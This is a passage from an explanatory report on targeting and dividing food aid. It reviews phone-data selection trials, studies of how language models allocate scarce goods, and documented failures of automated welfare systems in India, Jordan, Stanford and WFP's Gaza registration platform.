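The Novissi cash improved recipients' food security. In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 49,083 eligible people to receive five monthly payments of about $14 immediately or the same total later. Before the second group was paid, the first group's food security was 0.06 standard deviations higher, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. The gains were larger in Savanes, the northernmost region, and the researchers could not explain why, according to *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

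A model using phone records had selected everyone in the trial, which compared giving people cash now with giving it to them later. The trial therefore can't show whether choosing people by phone records did more good than choosing them by area.

The estimates of what better selection is worth come from simulations. In the Bangladesh paper, Aiken and colleagues give a household with consumption c a utility of c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) and set σ to 3, so that an extra dollar counts eight times as much for a household that consumes half as much. They then subtract the cost of selection from each programme's budget and compare the gain with that of perfect, free selection. In Bangladesh, the proxy means test achieved 58.5 percent of the ideal gain, the phone model 45.1 percent, community choice 38.8 percent and a lottery 32.6 percent. In Togo, the phone model came out slightly ahead of the proxy means test,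 at 68.1 against 65.7 percent, because it was relatively more accurate there and left more money for recipients. (The study's cost total for Togo implies $1.25 per household for the proxy means test, although the text gives $4. At $4, the phone model's lead would be larger.)

The phone model, the cheaper method, does better when a programme has little money for each household it must screen. If a visit costs $4, a programme with $10 per household would spend 40 percent of its budget on finding out whom to help. At that price, the phone model did better when the budget was below about $15 per household using the Bangladesh data, and below about $51 using the Togo data.

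### When nearly everyone is in need

Using any of these scores assumes that it matters which poor person gets help. In Togo's rural survey, by the measure used to judge the model, 76 percent of people were below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day, but there was only enough money to help 29 percent. Even a perfect model would therefore have left out at least 62 percent of the people below the line. About two thirds of those the study counted as "not poor" were also below it, so many of the model's inclusion errors sent cash to people who needed it. The model had to distinguish between degrees of poverty, which selection methods do worst when people's circumstances are similar. In such a place, helping everyone in the area looks better than fine selection, which takes money and time and adds mistakes that recipients will find hard to understand.

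The budget may not cover everyone, as with WFP's for 2027, and a ration can shrink only so much before it stops keeping anyone alive. A $4 million Novissi budget would have paid $26 each to all 154,238 people who registered, or about $89 each to 29 percent of them. In the 2022 simulations, every selection method did better than paying everyone, provided the number of recipients and the size of the payment were well chosen. For long-term poverty, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates that targeted payments could cut poverty to 1 percent across 19 countries for 21 percent of the cost of a universal income.

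Funding cuts force an agency to choose who gets aid, but it doesn't have to score every household. It can serve the worst-hit areas first, or draw lots among people who qualify. A lottery needs no data and gives everyone the same chance. It did much worse than the phone model in the Togo simulation and only moderately worse in Bangladesh, where the phone model was weaker. In a district where a model barely distinguishes between people's levels of need, its advantage over a lottery may be too small to justify the delay of using it.

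### What could be done in the same week

In an emergency, a model should be compared with the other methods that could select people in the same week. In Togo, those methods changed during 2020. In April the government used the voter roll, which was already available. The roll was a poor guide to poverty, but the first payments were meant for people whom the lockdown had put out of work. The phone model was not yet an option because it needed a new survey and records from both phone companies, and its first rural payments went out in November. By then the alternatives were an area map, a rule about occupations or a lottery, and the model beat all of them in the rural programme. A full household register scored better than the model but was still years away, so it made sense to use the phone model in the meantime and start building a register before the next crisis.

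A country with a recent survey and an agreement with its phone companies could have a model ready much sooner. A country without them would do better to start with the worst-hit areas and refine the list of recipients later. If the aid is food, someone should phone a few hundred households on both sides of the cut-off and ask what they ate yesterday, because a model that identifies poverty accurately can still miss people who are going without food.

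## What values does a language model bring to the division?

An official can read Optimus's objective, which is to minimise cost while giving everyone on the list enough nutrients. If she asks a language model to divide the food instead, she gets a plan, often with good-sounding reasons, but no written objective. The model learned from a huge amount of human text and then from people's ratings of its answers. Any priorities it has among hungry districts are a by-product of that training, and researchers have to infer them from its choices. In this section, "values" means the patterns they find and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

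An official can infer how a model values deaths in different districts by using the earlier three-district example. Delivering a ration takes 1 unit in district A and 3 units in district C. Suppose she tells the model that a ration in C prevents twice as many deaths as one in A, and asks where to send the next 300 units. She then repeats the question with three times as many deaths prevented, four times, and so on. A planner that minimises deaths would switch from A to C at three. If the model switches at two, that implies it weights a death in C as 1.5 deaths in A, while a switch at six implies a weight of half a death in A.

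This works only if the model's answers are consistent. If the switching point moves when the official rewords the question or lists C first, there is no single weight to find. An optimiser with a badly chosen weight is easier to correct, because the official can see the weight.

### The largest total or equal shares

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide items "fairly". Each prompt listed how much every person valued every item, typically with 5 people and 15 items, and the model had to assign each item to somebody. The researchers then scored each division in two ways. The first score is the total value people received, as a share of the highest possible total. The second measures envy. A division gets full marks if nobody values another person's bundle more than their own once one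 item is removed from the other bundle. Otherwise the score is the largest α for which

vᵢ(own bundle) ≥ α × vᵢ(other bundle minus one item)

holds for every pair of people, where vᵢ is the value that person i puts on a bundle. A score of 35 percent means that somebody values their own bundle at about a third of another person's, even without that bundle's best item.

The models achieved 92 to 94 percent of the highest possible total value but scored only 17 to 36 percent on avoiding envy. A conventional algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values scored 86 percent on the total and 100 percent on avoiding envy. The models could therefore have avoided nearly all the envy by giving up 6 to 8 points of the total. Their envy scores fell furthest when some people valued everything more highly than others did, which is when equal treatment lowers the total most. Changing the prompt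 from objects for people to heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams made little difference. On 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, the models were better at avoiding envy.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a smaller set of hand-made cases. The models they tested put efficiency first unless told to be fair, and tolerated large inequalities that people tend to reject.

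It is less clear that the models' apparent preference for the highest total is a value, since some of it may arise because that total is easier to work out. Cookson and colleagues told the models to answer without any reasoning. Giving each item to whoever lists the highest number for it is easy, whereas checking for envy means adding up whole bundles and comparing them. When the researchers listed the numbers item by item, which makes the highest one easier to spot, Claude and Gemini achieved higher totals.

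The same doubt applies to the largest of these experiments. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out maths and reading questions, one at a time, to 12 recipients, which were themselves smaller language models of differing ability. Each question stood for a job, so a recipient with more questions counted as better off. Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. For inequality the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two recipients' numbers of jobs, divided by twice the average number of jobs. It is 0 when everyone has the same number and close to 1 when one recipient has them all. The overall score multiplies efficiency by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. Each run lasted about 100 rounds, and the researchers used 63 sets of questions. Here are the best and worst models,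 with three simple rules for comparison:

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5 High (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Pick at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Pick whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Pick from the most efficient so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

(The scores don't exactly equal the product of the two columns, probably because they are averages over many runs.)

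Shi and colleagues conclude that most models strongly favour group output over equality, but the models' unequal divisions produced little extra output. GPT-5 was far less equal than random choice and only about 30 percent more efficient. The most efficient model, Hunyuan-TurboS, reached 69, compared with 122 for the rule that pursued only output. Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models, and two of the simple rules outscored all of them. The researchers trace part of the problem to recipients' initial ability ratings. Some models kept relying on these over actual results, which an allocator designed only to maximize output would have stopped doing.

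### Equal splits when equality is free

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested ten openly available models in a game where one player decides how to split a pot of money and the other can't stop it. Most models offered the other player close to half. The exceptions were Gemma 3, which offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered little.

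To compare the models with people, the researchers fitted a formula for how much the first player values giving away a share p:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money the player keeps. The second is a penalty for keeping more than half, and the third is a penalty for keeping less than half. When a player is giving away less than half, giving more raises v only if α is above 0.5. The formula therefore predicts an offer of half if α is above 0.5 and an offer of nothing if it is below. Cook and colleagues cite an average α of about 0.4 for people. They estimate α at between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models, and at about 0.2 for Maverick.

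These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones. In the splitting game, the two shares always add up to the whole pot, so an equal split doesn't reduce the total. In the other experiments, it did. Models may share equally only when doing so leaves the total unchanged, and otherwise favour the larger total. In food aid, equal shares usually reduce the total because some districts cost more to reach. The model was also one of the two players in the splitting game, or that player's adviser, so its offers may reflect how generous it is more than how it would divide food between strangers.

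### How wording changes the result

Small changes in the role or the story had large effects on the offers. When Cook and colleagues asked Mistral Small 3.2 to advise the player with the money, it suggested giving away about 6 percent. When they asked it to play that person, it offered about 51 percent. They also rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same best strategy, and offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero. For some models, an official who asks "what would you recommend?" will get a different plan from one who asks "what would you do?"

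Shi and colleagues tried to persuade ten of the models they tested to divide resources more equally. Threatening a penalty for inequality, or promising a reward for equality, raised the equality score by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most under threat, gaining 0.23 in equality and losing 18 points of efficiency. Presenting fairness as a value in its own right raised the equality score by only 0.02. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3's answer to one sentence, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. This is a problem in an emergency, because an official with no time to read would naturally ask for just the list.

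Wording can also help. When Cookson and colleagues told the models exactly which envy test to satisfy, the divisions became somewhat fairer, though they still got worse as fairness required giving up more of the total value. When the researchers removed every mention of fairness, people and goods and presented the same test as a maths puzzle, GPT-4o and Gemini no longer did worse as this trade-off grew, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured total value. The mathematical wording therefore worked better than the word "fair" for two of the three models. But an official who can state her objective mathematically can give it to an optimiser, which will satisfy the test whenever that is possible.

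### Whose claim comes first

How much weight a model gives each person matters as much as how it chooses between totals and equality. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on simplified choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The cases came from earlier studies with human participants and leave out the medical compatibility and regulations that govern real transplants, so they test priorities rather than an organ policy.

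When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly made the same choice as most people, which was the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched most people's choices less reliably on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer family members to support, while most people chose the one with more.

The differences were larger when considerations conflicted. Most people put age ahead of drinking, but they might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Many models put drinking first. The two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the lighter drinker regardless of age or health. A food planner following such a rule might send every sack to the district with the most children, even if the next district had almost as many and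 was much hungrier.

In cases that had divided people, most models often sided with the minority. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to how long the patient had been waiting.

Models can also be compared with official policy. Homelessness services in the United States generally try to help the most vulnerable households first. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, showed eight models ten pairs of household profiles drawn from records in St. Louis, Missouri, and asked which household in each pair should get long-term housing and which a place in an emergency shelter. When the models saw only forecasts of who would become homeless again, seven of the eight favoured the household at lower risk. That could be sensible if the aim is to give scarce housing to households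 likely to stay housed, but it reverses the policy. The prompt mentioned household need but didn't say how to rank it, so the models had to decide.

When given household details but no forecast, the models favoured the vulnerable household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others, as members of the public had in an earlier experiment with 458 online participants. The models' choices were therefore closer to those of untrained people than to the policy.

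### The same question twice

Each of those models mostly gave the same answer when the researchers repeated a pair ten times. The results were much worse on real case files. Pokharel and colleagues had two models rank 1,584 assessments of homeless people from 2021 to 2024, using their answers to questionnaires of up to 54 questions. The models compared a random 40 percent of the possible pairs, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking. They ran the whole procedure twice. The table shows how closely the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

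| Comparison | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, first run with second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek 7B, first run with second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama's first run with the official score | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| DeepSeek's first run with the official score | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The reasons also changed. Among families, living in a car slightly lowered a household's place in one Llama ranking and raised it in the other, though the analysis does not show which ranking had which effect.

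Disagreement with the official score is weak evidence against the models, since critics have accused that score of bias and of oversimplifying people's needs. Caseworkers didn't follow it closely. Among single adults, the official score ranked a household that received intensive help above one that didn't 69 percent of the time. Llama did so 62 percent of the time and DeepSeek about 52 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. For families and young people, neither the official scores nor the models did much better than chance, partly because what a household gets depends on which housing is free that week.

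Inconsistency between runs of the same model on the same files is harder to excuse, because who gets housing then depends on which run the official happened to use. These were very small models, though, and larger ones may be more consistent. The researchers chose them because confidential records could not leave their own computers. An aid agency with a register of refugees could face the same restriction, although it would have better local models to choose from today.

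The kidney experiments exposed a different problem, that the models expressed too little uncertainty. About 17 percent of people's choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 percent for the models. That comparison is a little unfair because it sets many people against a single model, and a single official would also give one answer. But when Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the cases and the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" or "both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most models.

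When two villages have equal claims to food, a lottery may be the fairest way to decide between them. A model that always names a winner, with reasons, gives the official no sign that the claims were equal, so the official may not consider a lottery.

Further training helps with some of this. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four models, training them further on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. The most improved model, Qwen 3 14B, went from predicting 58 percent of the same people's other choices to predicting 77 percent. A decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of simple questions that an official could read, did about as well, at 78 percent.

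The fine-tuned models also learned to flip coins, but usually in the wrong cases. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. An official could not treat a model's coin flip as a sign that a case was close.

### Are all lives worth the same?

Humanitarian agencies are supposed to help according to need, whatever a person's nationality. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models value lives equally. They described outcomes as "N units of X", where X might be lives in a particular country, and estimated a utility for each outcome from the model's choices. They then fitted a logarithmic curve for each country, of the form

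U(N) = a + b × ln N

and worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. If two countries have the same b and the first has an a that is higher by b × ln 2, one life in the first counts as much as two in the second. By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

If such weights carried over to food aid, a model dividing money between countries could favour some nationalities without mentioning nationality in its reasons. The shape of the curve is also troubling, because on a logarithmic curve with a single b, going from 10 lives saved to 20 adds as much utility as going from 10,000 to 20,000. A planner that worked this way would badly undervalue large famines. But the researchers chose the curve, and choosing between two abstract numbers of lives is very different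 from choosing between two districts with known costs and needs.

Such preferences may also be too unstable to measure. Cook and colleagues point to work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, among others, that challenges the reliability of current tests. The effects of wording in the experiments above give some support to that criticism. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) offers a way to measure the problem by adding an outside influence to the prompt, such as a survey favouring the richer of two neighbourhoods, then reversing it and recording how far the choices move. The audit included GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, and the paper explains how to extend the method to exchange rates between groups. An exchange rate that shifts with an invented survey would be a poor guide to what the model will do in a real emergency.

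### What carries over to food

None of these experiments involved feeding a district. A kidney or a housing place goes to one person, whereas an agency can cut rations in half. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, the recipients were software and the goods were maths and reading questions. The four main experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier, most of which developers have since replaced. Shi and colleagues again reported on 20 models and reached the same main conclusions when they published their benchmark at a conference in July 2026.

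One model's ranking of drinkers and young people is therefore unlikely to be a good guide to how a current model would divide flour. Newer models may also be better at the arithmetic that fairness requires, but better general ability doesn't guarantee better allocation. Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on a popular leaderboard for chat models but came 19th of 20 in the benchmark. Sensitivity to wording is a more general concern, because it appeared in several experiments with different models and tasks.

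A country office can check this before using a model. It could give the model last winter's figures for each district, ask for a division, and then change things that shouldn't matter, such as the districts' names, their order in the table or the length of the answer. If those changes altered the division, the office would know not to rely on the model to set priorities. The office could also raise the need in the remote district step by step until the model moved food there, which would show how much weight the model gave that need. Whether the plan would look fair to the people who have to live with it is a separate test. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares models' judgements of fairness with people's.

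Even if the weight proved steady, the office could have written it down itself. Cookson and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by having a language model interpret the situation and a conventional algorithm make the division. In food aid, the model could read field reports and suggest that people in one district don't know how to cook sorghum, or that a figure for another looks like a typing error. Staff would check those suggestions and set the weights, and a planner such as Optimus would compute the plan.

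## How have automated allocations failed?

The best-documented failures of automated allocation involve software such as fingerprint readers, record matching and points formulas, which is much simpler than a language model. In several, the software did roughly what people had set it up to do, and the harm came from a bad rule, bad data or a lack of money. Better software would fix only some of these failures.

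### Identity checks that turn away eligible people

India's largest welfare programme sells subsidised grain through licensed shops. Some of the grain never reaches the families it is meant for, because dealers can record a sale that didn't happen, or hand over less than they record, and sell the rest at the market price. To stop this, the eastern state of Jharkhand installed machines in the shops to check buyers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, the national biometric ID. If no one in a family has a linked ID and a fingerprint the machine can read, the family may get no grain.

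*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a trial of the change, covering about 15 million beneficiaries. The state introduced the fingerprint machines earlier in some areas, chosen at random, so the researchers could compare them with the others. The fingerprint check alone did not reduce corruption. It made collecting grain slightly more costly for the average family, and families that had not linked an ID beforehand received about 10 percent less.

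A fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop, but not how much rice she took home. The state also kept sending each shop its full allotment, whatever the machine had recorded.

In 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. Suppose a shop should give 20 kilograms to each of 100 families, so it receives 2,000 kilograms, and the machine records sales of 1,600. The state assumes that the other 400 are still in the shop and sends only 1,600 the next month. If the grain is there, every family gets its full ration. If the dealer has stolen and sold it, he has only 16 kilograms for each family, so each gets 4 kilograms less than it should.

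Corruption fell after this change, but so did the rations that families received. The researchers estimate that about a fifth to a third of the fall in government spending came from smaller rations for beneficiaries, and the rest from reduced leakage. At some point during the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits.

Researchers disagree about how much credit the fingerprint check deserves. In a critique published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors objected that summaries of the study implied there was experimental evidence that the checks had reduced leakage, when there was none. They are right that there was no such evidence for the checks alone. The evidence that corruption fell comes from the later change in deliveries, which the state did not introduce at random, so other changes at the time could explain part of the fall.

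The machines caused some of the exclusion because they need a working connection and a readable fingerprint. The ID-linking requirement and the delivery rule were policies. A clerk following the same delivery rule with a paper ledger would have sent the same short delivery. The older system of paper cards turned away fewer eligible people but made theft easier. A shopkeeper who knows his customers can serve someone whose fingerprints are too worn to scan, but he can also cheat them. The state could have kept the machines while letting shops serve a limited number of people without a fingerprint scan and starting the stock count from what was actually on the shelves.

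Biometric checks have since spread further. In August 2026 the southern state of Telangana launched smart ration cards for 10.5 million families, which let any eligible family member collect grain after a biometric check, according to Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*. A month earlier, officials reviewing progress in Hyderabad, the state capital, found that 778,000 people had not completed biometric registration, with two weeks left before the deadline. They planned special camps, and the state told staff to visit people at home, as ETV Bharat (2026) reports. The visits would help people like the families in Jharkhand without a linked ID, if they happen before anyone loses a ration.

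### Records linked to the wrong person

Telangana already had trouble deciding who should hold a ration card. Families qualify if their income is below a limit, they own no car, and nobody in the family has a regular job or runs a business such as a shop or a rice mill. Officials used to check this by visiting families. In 2016 the state gave them Samagra Vedika, software that collects records about a person from up to 30 government databases and flags families that seem to break a rule.

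The databases share no ID number, and clerks spell the same name in many ways, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) explains this method, known as entity resolution. The software first groups records that might match, so that it doesn't have to compare every record with every other. It then scores each pair for similarity on details such as name, address and date of birth, and treats pairs that pass a cut-off as belonging to the same person. Finally, it combines the linked records into one profile.

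A loose cut-off finds more car owners but also links more cars to people who don't own one. Because few poor families own cars, even a small error rate can mean that many of the flagged families don't have one. Suppose the software checks a million families, of whom 20,000 own a car. It finds 95 percent of the owners, or 19,000, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, or 9,800. About a third of the flagged families have no car. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, nearly three quarters of the flagged families would have no car.

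The state has said that the software links a car or house to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases. If "cases" means all the families checked, rather than only those flagged, a much larger share of the flags could be wrong.

Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes how a software error denied subsidized rice to Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living. The state cancelled her family's ration card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for four years, and rejected it in 2021 because the software had matched her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller with cancer, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The card would have let her buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at 1 rupee a kilogram instead of about 40.

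A charity helped her trace the car's registration number and find the real owner. Officials agreed that the match was wrong but refused her again, incorrectly saying that her family earned too much. She was still waiting in January 2024.

The software produced the false match, but officials caused the four-year delay and the second refusal, and nobody visited her home. Officials could have overruled the match by giving reasons and evidence, though such human review often fails.

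It is hard to say how many families lost their cards because of false matches. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, but that count starts two years before the software did and includes some families who did not qualify. Deccan Herald reports that the cancellations also followed a 2016 directive from the central government, so there would have been a purge even without Samagra Vedika.

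In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field, and that check provides the best figures. Of the roughly 1.9 million families affected, 491,899 applied. By July the state had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent. Only about a quarter of the families had applied, so this doesn't quite support Pulitzer Center's conclusion that at least 7.5 percent of the cancellations were wrong. The true rate could be lower if families with strong claims were more likely to apply. It could also be higher, since some families may have moved, given up or never heard of the check, and the state was judging its own mistakes.

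Outsiders have not been able to measure the error rate. The state refused to release the source code, saying that the company that built the software had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year planning to run invented records through EntityMatch, the commercial product on which Samagra Vedika is based, but the price was too high.

Jayesh Ranjan, a senior official in the state's IT department, said that the old inspections depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That may well be true, but an inspector who visited Bee's family, with 13 people in three rooms, would have seen that they had no car. Software and inspections can work together if the software flags suspicious records and a person confirms each one before a family loses its food. WFP requires a staff member to decide on every suspected duplicate, which is meant to prevent the same error.

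Telangana used the same software for new cards in January 2024, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). Since January 2025 it has issued 1.63 million new cards, which cover 6.1 million people. In January 2026 it was preparing another round of cancellations. ETV Bharat's *రేషన్కార్డుదారులకు షాకింగ్ న్యూస్!* (2026) reports that officials in the Karimnagar area thought more than 50,000 of the area's 1.1 million cards were bogus. They sent ration dealers lists of names to check and promised to act only on names that a check confirmed. Checking before cancelling is an improvement, although dealers have an interest in which cards stay active. It is unclear whether Samagra Vedika produced the lists.

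### A poor measure of need

A system can match every record correctly and still leave out people who need help. Jordan's government launched the Takaful programme in 2019 with World Bank support. It pays poor families roughly $56 to $192 a month, according to CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University. The country's National Aid Fund first screens out families that fail basic conditions. It then ranks the rest from poorest to richest with a formula that uses 57 indicators, and pays the poorest first until the money runs out, according to Digital Watch's *Poverty targeting algorithms expose flawed World Bank cash transfer program in Jordan*. The indicators include water consumption and the age of the family's car.

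Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that many people miss out on aid because their hardship doesn't match the formula's criteria for poverty. AP (2023) reports that they include owners of modest businesses. A licensed shop counts as a sign of wealth, even if it has few customers. Electricity use can also be misleading, because a poor family in a draughty flat may need more heating than a richer one in a new building.

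The organisation based its findings on interviews with applicants and officials and on World Bank documents. Interviews can show that the formula excludes people in need, but not how often. The studies of similar formulas in nine African countries give better evidence on frequency. Basic versions of those formulas missed most of the poor, though Jordan's may do better or worse.

According to Human Rights Watch, the World Bank has acknowledged problems with this kind of targeting and claims that new technology will make it more accurate, reliable and efficient. Faster data collection could correct out-of-date records, but it would help less in the shopkeeper's case, because a more recent copy of her business licence still wouldn't show that she has no customers.

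Even a perfect ranking would have left some poor families without money, because the World Bank's loan could not cover everyone in need (The Intercept, 2023). Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to move to universal social protection instead. This would end the ranking errors, but each family would get less unless the budget grew.

Human judgement would not automatically have been fairer. A social worker applying the same 57 indicators would have excluded the same families. In Human Rights Watch's *How Flawed Policies Lead to Flawed Technology* (2023), Amos Toh discusses how such faults begin in policy. Social workers using their own judgement could notice that a shop was failing, but they might also favour people they knew. In Bangladesh, village meetings found only half as many of the poorest households as a formula did. Jordan could keep the ranking and reserve part of the budget for families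 that social workers put forward, which would give the shopkeeper a second chance.

### A rule that left out the junior doctors

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, a hospital group in California, used a points formula to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. ProPublica reported that month that the list included only seven of the group's more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors still training in a specialty. Many residents were treating COVID patients every day.

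*MIT Technology Review* published an account of the formula a few days later. Staff got more points the older they were, and those over 65 or under 25 got extra points. Residents are mostly between those ages, so they scored low. Staff also got points according to how common COVID had been among people in their job and department. Residents missed out on those points because they rotate between departments. The formula also didn't count how much contact people had with infected patients, so a senior doctor working from home could rank above a resident on a COVID ward.

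When residents protested, a Stanford manager told them that the algorithm clearly hadn't worked, but it had added up the points correctly. Ethicists and infectious disease specialists had spent weeks on the rules, which needed no machine learning and could have been applied by a clerk with a calculator. The vaccine shortage meant that somebody had to wait, but it doesn't explain why the residents did. The faults were the missing department in the data and the policy on what earned points.

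A committee choosing names by hand might have favoured its own senior colleagues, but it would probably have noticed that the list included almost no residents. The people using the formula could also have checked for this in a few minutes by counting the chosen staff by job before announcing the result.

The residents demonstrated inside the hospital, the press covered it, and Stanford quickly apologised and changed its plan. Bismillah Bee had no such influence over the officials who refused her.

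An aid agency could make the same mistake with herders or displaced families, who may not belong to any one district and so may be missing from a plan that divides food by district. A wrong assumption about how people live can also affect a whole country. Malawi's drought insurance did not pay out on time in 2016 because its model was based on a type of maize that many farmers no longer grew.

### Theft of the data

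People who register for food aid also take a risk with their personal data. On 14 May 2026 intruders broke into People Portal, the WFP application that people in Gaza use to register for food and cash, and exposed the records of about 600,000 households. Bir (2026), in *UN food agency data breach exposes 600,000 Gaza households*, reports that the data included names, ID numbers, mobile numbers and locations. The breach may be the largest known of aid recipients' data, according to ICTJ's *Data of 600,000 Gaza Households Exposed in WFP Cyber-Attack* (2026). More than 2 million people in Gaza had given their details to the application.

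WFP may have had a chance to prevent the breach. An anonymous whistleblower told the news organisation The New Humanitarian that two days beforehand, an independent expert had warned the agency of weaknesses in the application. WFP's Palestine team reportedly passed the warning to headquarters in Rome, where security staff said they had fixed the problem, but intruders got in the same day. The African Mirror carried this account, which nobody has publicly confirmed.

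WFP told recipients about the breach on Telegram on 31 May, 17 days after it happened. It then suspended the registration platform while it investigated, according to The Record. In a war, a list that links names to neighbourhoods could help someone find and attack a family. In *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked*, Fatafta, Coppi and Khan (2026) published a joint statement from civil society groups and experts calling on the agency to protect the people affected.

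The weakness in the application was a software fault, but WFP decided how much data to collect, how long to keep it and when to warn people. The breach alone did not deprive anyone of food, though the suspension meant that people who had not yet signed up could no longer register this way.

Before the application was introduced, people had to register in person, which WFP describes as slow. In Gaza, waiting in a long queue could also be dangerous. Paper registers hold the same sensitive information, but a thief has to reach the office and can carry away only a limited number of them, whereas one break-in on a central system can expose everyone's data.

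WFP could reduce the damage from a future breach without going back to paper. Planning with a tool such as Optimus requires data on how many people will collect food at each delivery point, and perhaps how many are nursing mothers. It doesn't require their names or phone numbers. The agency needs those to register people and hand out the food, but it could store them separately from the planning data and delete location records it no longer uses.

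### Systems that feed one another

The failures so far each centred on a single system. In *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response*, Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2022) consider what could happen when several work together. Both worked at UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data and AI initiative. Their example is a hypothetical flood response that they neither simulated nor observed, so it shows a possible risk but not how likely it is.

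In one example, an outside company uses AI to select and clean satellite images. An analyst uses a second AI system to turn the images into a flood map. Another team puts the map into a planner, which finds the people worst affected and chooses a route to them. A response team then takes aid along the route.

Suppose the map is right but the planner sends a team to the wrong place. The team assumes its copy of the map is wrong and reports an error to the analyst, who then enters false information into the mapping system. This makes the next map worse, so the planner produces a worse route. This time the team blames the planner, and the people who run it adjust it even though the map caused the error. Each system might have passed its own tests, yet the errors grow because people keep correcting the wrong system.

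Errors can add up even without bad feedback. If three systems in a chain are each right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 percent of the time. Someone who checks each one separately could easily overestimate how reliable the final plan is.

A response run entirely by hand would have had some of the same problems, because people also blame the wrong colleague. But an analyst who hears a complaint can phone the team and ask what it saw on the road. A system that learns automatically from every reported error has no such check unless someone builds one. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also argues that failures in teams of people and AI systems can cause further failures, and that fixing one technical part often misses the underlying cause. Like the flood example, this argument is conceptual.

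In a simpler real case in Jharkhand, shop machines recorded sales, and the state's delivery rule treated any grain without a recorded sale as stock still in the shop. Even if the recorded sales were accurate and the subtraction correct, families would go short if the dealer had sold the remaining grain off the books.

Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz recommend mapping how information moves between the systems, making someone responsible for the whole network, and testing the systems together. For the flood response, the agencies could replay a past flood whose road closures they know, plant one error in the map, and see whether the correction reaches the analyst or goes to the people running the planner.

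## What does a plan assume about the people who must accept it?

Each plan in the three-district example was best only if everybody cooperated. The same is true of Optimus's plans, because its equations cover prices, ports and nutrients, but not a ministry that withholds a permit or a driver who refuses to take a road. Local staff can add such problems as constraints when they review a plan, but only if they foresee them. A plan usually assumes that the person who approves it has the authority to do so, understands it, speaks for the people who will carry it out, and won't change her mind halfway through.

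### How a signed plan breaks

In the three-district example, the plan that feeds the most people divides 6,000 units among 4,000 people in district A and 1,333 in B. The 2,000 people in C, who are the hungriest, get nothing. Suppose a country director signs this plan on a Monday.

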